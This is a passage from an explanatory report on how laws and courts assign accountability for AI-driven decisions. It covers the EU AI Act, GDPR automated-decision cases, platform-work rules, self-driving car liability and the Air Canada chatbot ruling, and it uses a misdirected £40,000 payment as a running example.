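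If that is right, a company could change whom people blame by changing how it describes its software. The payments manager might get too much of the blame if everyone calls the agent a tool and too little if they call it Alex, although she had the same evidence and the same few seconds either way. Nyilasy and colleagues recommend documenting who can override the AI and which of its recommendations are mandatory. The payments office should also record what the manager saw and how long she had to look at it, because after a loss people will probably remember the agent's name better than what it was allowed to do.

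## How do laws and courts assign authority and accountability?

Lawmakers and courts have four main ways of settling who answers for a machine's decisions. They can require a competent person to oversee the machine, give the people it affects a right to human review, restrict how software supervises workers, or make whoever controls the system pay for the harm it does. Flemisch and colleagues proposed a rule for cars that those with more control should carry more of the responsibility. The law follows that rule only in some places, and much of it would not cover the £40,000 payment.

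### Requiring a competent overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including software that employers use to choose, evaluate or dismiss staff, and software that rates people's creditworthiness. Article 14 requires the company that develops such a system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is running. The left-hand column below summarizes the abilities that the European Commission's *Article 14* lists for those people.

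| What the overseer must be able to do | In the payments office |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and watch for anomalies | The manager knows that the agent can confuse similar names |
| Remain aware of automation bias | She knows that people tend to approve whatever the agent recommends |
| Interpret the output correctly | She knows what evidence lies behind "clean match" |
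| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can refuse a payment |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | She can halt the day's batch |

The manager could refuse payments, but she did not know what a clean match meant. Under the Act, her lack of understanding would be partly a design fault.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also tell workers before using the system on them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months if it controls them. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a serious risk, it must suspend use. A manager who has four seconds for each of 400 invoices could argue that she lacked support, but neither article sets a maximum workload or a minimum share of errors that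 an overseer must catch.

Companies do not have to comply with either article yet. The National Law Review explains that the rules for most high-risk uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as employment, education and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer could therefore buy hiring software in November 2027 and use it for years without these rules applying, unless replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

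Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and argued that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they often cannot. He thought the policies could also do harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm more easily if it can point to a human overseer. Both the agency and the vendor can then blame that person when something goes wrong.

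Article 14 names automation bias but only requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. Awareness may not help much, since even the circuit-board inspectors who tried hard missed defects after a robot had checked the boards.

The Act goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, generally requiring two competent people to confirm each match separately. Suppose each person caught errors at the 13.6% rate of Anthropic's software testers. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%, of errors. People may be better at checking faces, which is a different task, but two weak checks would still miss most errors.

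Green proposes an alternative he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. This puts the burden on the people who choose the system. The process suits a benefits agency better than a private payments office, which has no public to approve its decisions, but a company could still gather evidence that its oversight works by testing its reviewers on planted errors before relying on them.

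His criticism is weaker for tasks that people do better than the machine, where Vaccaro and colleagues found that teams tend to gain. Requiring an overseer is easier to defend for those tasks, but the AI Act does not distinguish them from tasks the machine does better.

As written, the AI Act largely holds parties accountable for what they control. The developer is responsible for the design and the company using the system for the staffing, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The Act does not fine the individual overseer, but it does not stop her employer from disciplining her for missing an error that most people would have missed.

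None of this would help with the £40,000, because the payments office is British and, even in the EU, paying companies' invoices is not on the high-risk list. The Act gives more protection to people whose lives a system may affect than to companies that may lose money through it. If the same office used software to time and rate its clerks, that software would probably be on the list.

### A right to human review

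Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the person has explicitly agreed. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision.

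Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A company could try to avoid it by having someone click "approve" on whatever the software recommends, or by buying a score from another firm and claiming to have made the decision itself.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave her a poor rating. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time.

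The judges were worried that the woman would have no way to get an explanation if only the lender counted as having made the decision. She could ask the lender, but it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but would have had no duty to tell her. The ruling therefore assigns the legal duty to whoever has what Aghion and Tirole call real authority. It does not define how heavily a lender must rely on the score to count as drawing on it "strongly". A lender that follows the score 99% of the time clearly qualifies, but one that follows it 70% of the time might not.

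In February 2025 the court added a duty to explain. A phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The judges held that the customer was entitled to a clear account of the procedure and principles actually used on their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined human involvement in such decisions in April 2023. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software detected signs of fraud, and it argued that employees in a specialist team had reviewed the cases. The judges were not convinced that this review was much more than symbolic, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge the reviewers had. They ordered Uber to give drivers information about the decisions. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court also treated automatic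 deductions from drivers' earnings as automated decisions.

Two years earlier, a lower court had found enough human involvement in Uber's review process. Judges can evidently disagree about how much is enough, which makes it hard for a company to predict whether its own process will pass.

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending or permanently closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022, and for not telling drivers enough about it. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, calls it the second-largest GDPR fine so far. Uber has stopped the practices and appealed.

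CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection authority, reports that the Dutch regulator found a complete absence of human intervention in this case, so it did not have to judge whether a review was merely symbolic. The Dutch regulator's deputy chair, quoted in Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), argued that a person should have reviewed the decisions first. The Amsterdam ruling shows that a company that hires reviewers would also have to prove that their review was more than symbolic.

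A measure of human influence such as Douer and Meyer's could help with that proof but would not be enough by itself. A company whose reviewers had never overruled the software in 10,000 cases would need other evidence that they had actually examined the cases, such as notes from conversations with drivers.

Britain has kept its own version of the GDPR, which Parliament loosened in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies there may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell people, let them object and provide human intervention on request. The rules cover decisions with no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts, like the judges in Amsterdam, will have to decide what involvement counts as meaningful.

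When courts look past the official decision-maker to whoever shaped the result, accountability follows control more closely than it first appears to. The benefit to the affected person is less certain, because Article 22 can bring a human into the process but does not require that human to be more accurate than the software.

The supplier who never got the £40,000 could not use Article 22, which protects people, not companies. A self-employed supplier might try, but demanding payment under the contract would be much easier. The reasoning in these cases still fits the payments office well. The manager drew strongly on the words "clean match", and her approval of the whole batch closely resembles the symbolic review that did not persuade the Amsterdam court. By that reasoning, the people who produced the match made much of the decision.

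### Limiting what software may do as a supervisor

The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 covers people who find paid work through digital platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo, about 43 million in the EU. If a platform controls their work, the directive presumes that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. It also sets rules for the software that manages these workers, including those who are self-employed.

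| | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Banned | Processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state or their private conversations; collecting data while they are not working or offering to work; predicting whether they will exercise rights such as joining a union; inferring their health, ethnic origin, migration status, religion or sexual orientation; identifying them by searching a biometric database |
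| A person must decide | Whether to restrict, suspend or close an account, end a contract, or do anything equally harmful |
| A person must review if asked | Those decisions and others, such as a refusal to pay; the platform must reply within two weeks |
| Workers must learn | Which systems monitor them and what those systems record; which decisions software makes or supports; the main factors and how much each one counts |

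The platform must also give written reasons for a suspension or a refusal to pay, no later than the day the decision takes effect. It may not use software in a way that puts undue pressure on workers or endangers their health, a rule that could help a courier whose app keeps shortening his delivery times.

Requiring a person to decide beforehand protects workers better than letting them ask for a review afterwards. Suppose software wrongly selects 100 drivers for suspension, and human reviewers catch 60% of the mistakes they see. If the software suspends the drivers at once and half of them ask for a review, 30 get their accounts back after losing some income. If the reviewers decide every case before the suspension takes effect, 60 drivers never lose their accounts.

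Such mistakes seem to be common. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing.

A person who decides 100 suspensions in one click would comply with the rule's wording but defeat its purpose. The directive tries to prevent this by requiring platforms to provide enough overseers, with the competence, training and authority to override the software. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline overseers for doing this work. Article 26 of the AI Act contains no such protection. The recruiting director's team showed why overseers need it, since people who disagreed with the software had to defend themselves to their colleagues. The directive also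 requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their systems at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. All but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). Haász (2026) names the four as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia, so Lithuania may have finished at the last moment or they may have overlooked it.

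The other 23 countries are at different stages. According to Haász, Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had put parts of the directive into effect. Simet and Bacciarelli count eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Stawiska adds that unions fear some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law.

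A driver in Berlin cannot normally rely on the directive in a lawsuit against a private platform until Germany passes a law implementing it, though she can still rely on the GDPR. The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, which puts pressure on governments but gives the driver no remedy. In 2025, the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for delaying a different directive, on whistleblowers.

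The directive also leaves out employees who don't work through a platform, such as an Amazon warehouse picker in Poland, even if software times her every scan. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for all workers.

US states have mostly relied on discrimination and privacy law, and they are less strict about who must make the final decision.

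| State | Applies from | Main rule for employers |
|---|---|---|
| California, civil rights rules | 1 October 2025 | Discrimination law covers automated decisions, and employers must keep the related data for four years |
| Illinois | 1 January 2026 | Employers may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, and must tell workers when they use AI for these decisions |
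| California, privacy rules | 1 January 2027 for systems already in use | Businesses must give notice before automating significant decisions, explain them on request and, with exceptions, let people opt out |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Employers must give notice, explain an unfavourable decision and offer human review; this 2026 law replaces a broader one from 2024 that never took effect |

Unlike the EU directive, none of these rules requires a person to make dismissal decisions. California's privacy rules come closest to defining real human involvement. They exempt a decision only if a reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, considers it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Zheng and colleagues set a similar standard for substantive approval. If Andon Labs were large enough to be covered, the people who carried out Luna's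 dismissal of a shop worker would have to show that they had examined the attendance record and had the authority to keep him.

The European version matches accountability to control most closely, since the platform that sets up the software must also explain it, staff the oversight and protect the overseers. Illinois's ban on discriminatory effects also links the two, by making the employer answer for the software's results. The employer therefore doesn't benefit from adding a reviewer who never changes those results.

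The payments manager is an ordinary employee of a British company, so none of these laws protects her. If she were instead a freelance bookkeeper in Italy who got the job through a platform, and the platform's software marked her down for the lost £40,000, a person would have to decide whether to suspend her account. She could demand written reasons and a review, and could point out that the summary had hidden the bank account. The directive would not determine how much of the blame was hers.

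### Making whoever controls the system pay

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility away from the person in the driving seat. A car qualifies as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone controlling it or watching the road in case they need to step in. For each type of car, a company must take legal responsibility for how it drives. While the system is driving, the person in the seat is legally the "user-in-charge", and prosecutors cannot charge her with speeding or dangerous driving. She still has duties unrelated to steering, such as having insurance.

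The car may signal her to take over. The signal must be noticeable and give her enough time to prepare, and she keeps her immunity until that time runs out. After that, she has a driver's responsibilities. The Act is therefore meant to match responsibility to control at every moment. Whether it works will depend on how much time regulators require, since someone who has been reading needs longer to prepare than someone who has been looking out of the window.

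The Act would not have helped Rafaela Vasquez, the only person prosecuted over the Tempe crash. Uber's test car relied on her to watch the road, so it would not have counted as self-driving under the British test, and she would have had the same liability as an ordinary driver. The Act protects only people who no longer have to supervise the car. It does make it an offence to market a car misleadingly as self-driving, which should at least make it clearer to drivers whether they have to supervise. The government has planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

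Victims need compensation as well as someone to prosecute. Under an earlier British law, from 2018, the insurer pays when a self-driving car causes an accident, so an injured pedestrian doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

American juries have to divide responsibility themselves when a car and its driver share the driving. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, a driver-assistance system. While he was reaching down for a phone he had dropped, the car went through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed. Tesla argued that this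 made him solely responsible. The victims' lawyers replied that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and encouraged them to trust it too much.

In August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone. Tesla therefore owed about $243 million, although the jury found McGee about twice as responsible. Punitive damages are meant to deter, and a company that sells millions of cars can prevent more crashes than one driver can. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

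The verdict comes closer to Flemisch and colleagues' rule than the outcome in Tempe did, because it holds both the distracted driver and the designer responsible. But another jury could assign different percentages on the same evidence, so a manufacturer cannot calculate in advance how much it will owe for a design that depends on an attentive driver. After this case, though, it can no longer assume that the driver will bear all the cost.

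In the EU, the new Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It applies to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so a person injured by defective software can claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. The claimant still has to show that the product was defective and caused the harm. If the technology's complexity makes this excessively difficult, a court may presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely. Courts can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence.

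The directive ties liability to control. Manufacturers can usually escape liability for a defect that did not exist when they sold the product, unless it comes from something still under their control, such as a software update or the lack of a security update they should have supplied. A company that keeps changing an AI model after the sale remains responsible for what the model does. Someone else who substantially modifies the product outside the manufacturer's control can become liable as if they had made it.

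No one could recover the £40,000 under this directive, even in an EU country. Only individuals can claim under it, and it covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, not purely financial loss. The Commission proposed a separate directive on fault in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

A small Canadian case resembles the payments office more closely. After his grandmother died in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its actual policy did not allow claims after travel. It argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal member called this "a remarkable submission" and understood it to mean that the chatbot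 was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

In February 2024 the tribunal found that Air Canada had been negligent and ordered it to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline pointed out that the correct policy was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal saw no reason for customers to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the reasoning is ordinary. A company is responsible to its customers for what the software it provides them does, even if no one at the company could have predicted the particular mistake.

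The payments company likewise still owes the right supplier £40,000, because paying somebody else does not settle the debt, and blaming the agent would not change that. English law generally lets it recover a mistaken payment from the company that received it, though a recipient who has spent the money in good faith may have a defence. It would probably have no claim against its bank. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank's basic duty is to carry out a customer's clear instruction, not to judge whether the payment is wise.

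If the money cannot be recovered from whoever received it, the company can try to recover its loss from the supplier of the agent. That claim depends mainly on their contract, which may limit the supplier's liability to a few months' fees. English courts can strike out an unreasonable limit in a supplier's standard terms, but they are less inclined to do so for a business that could have negotiated a better one. The supplier may in turn have accepted similar limits from the developer of the underlying model. Three companies may each have had some control over the error, while the one that used the agent bears nearly all of the loss. That is fair if the company's own staff wrote the matching rule, but if the supplier wrote it and would not let anyone inspect it, the contract puts the loss on a company that did not control the rule.

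The manager's employer might still dismiss her for approving the payment. If she qualified to claim unfair dismissal, a tribunal would ask whether the employer had acted reasonably, and a record of what she saw would be her best evidence.
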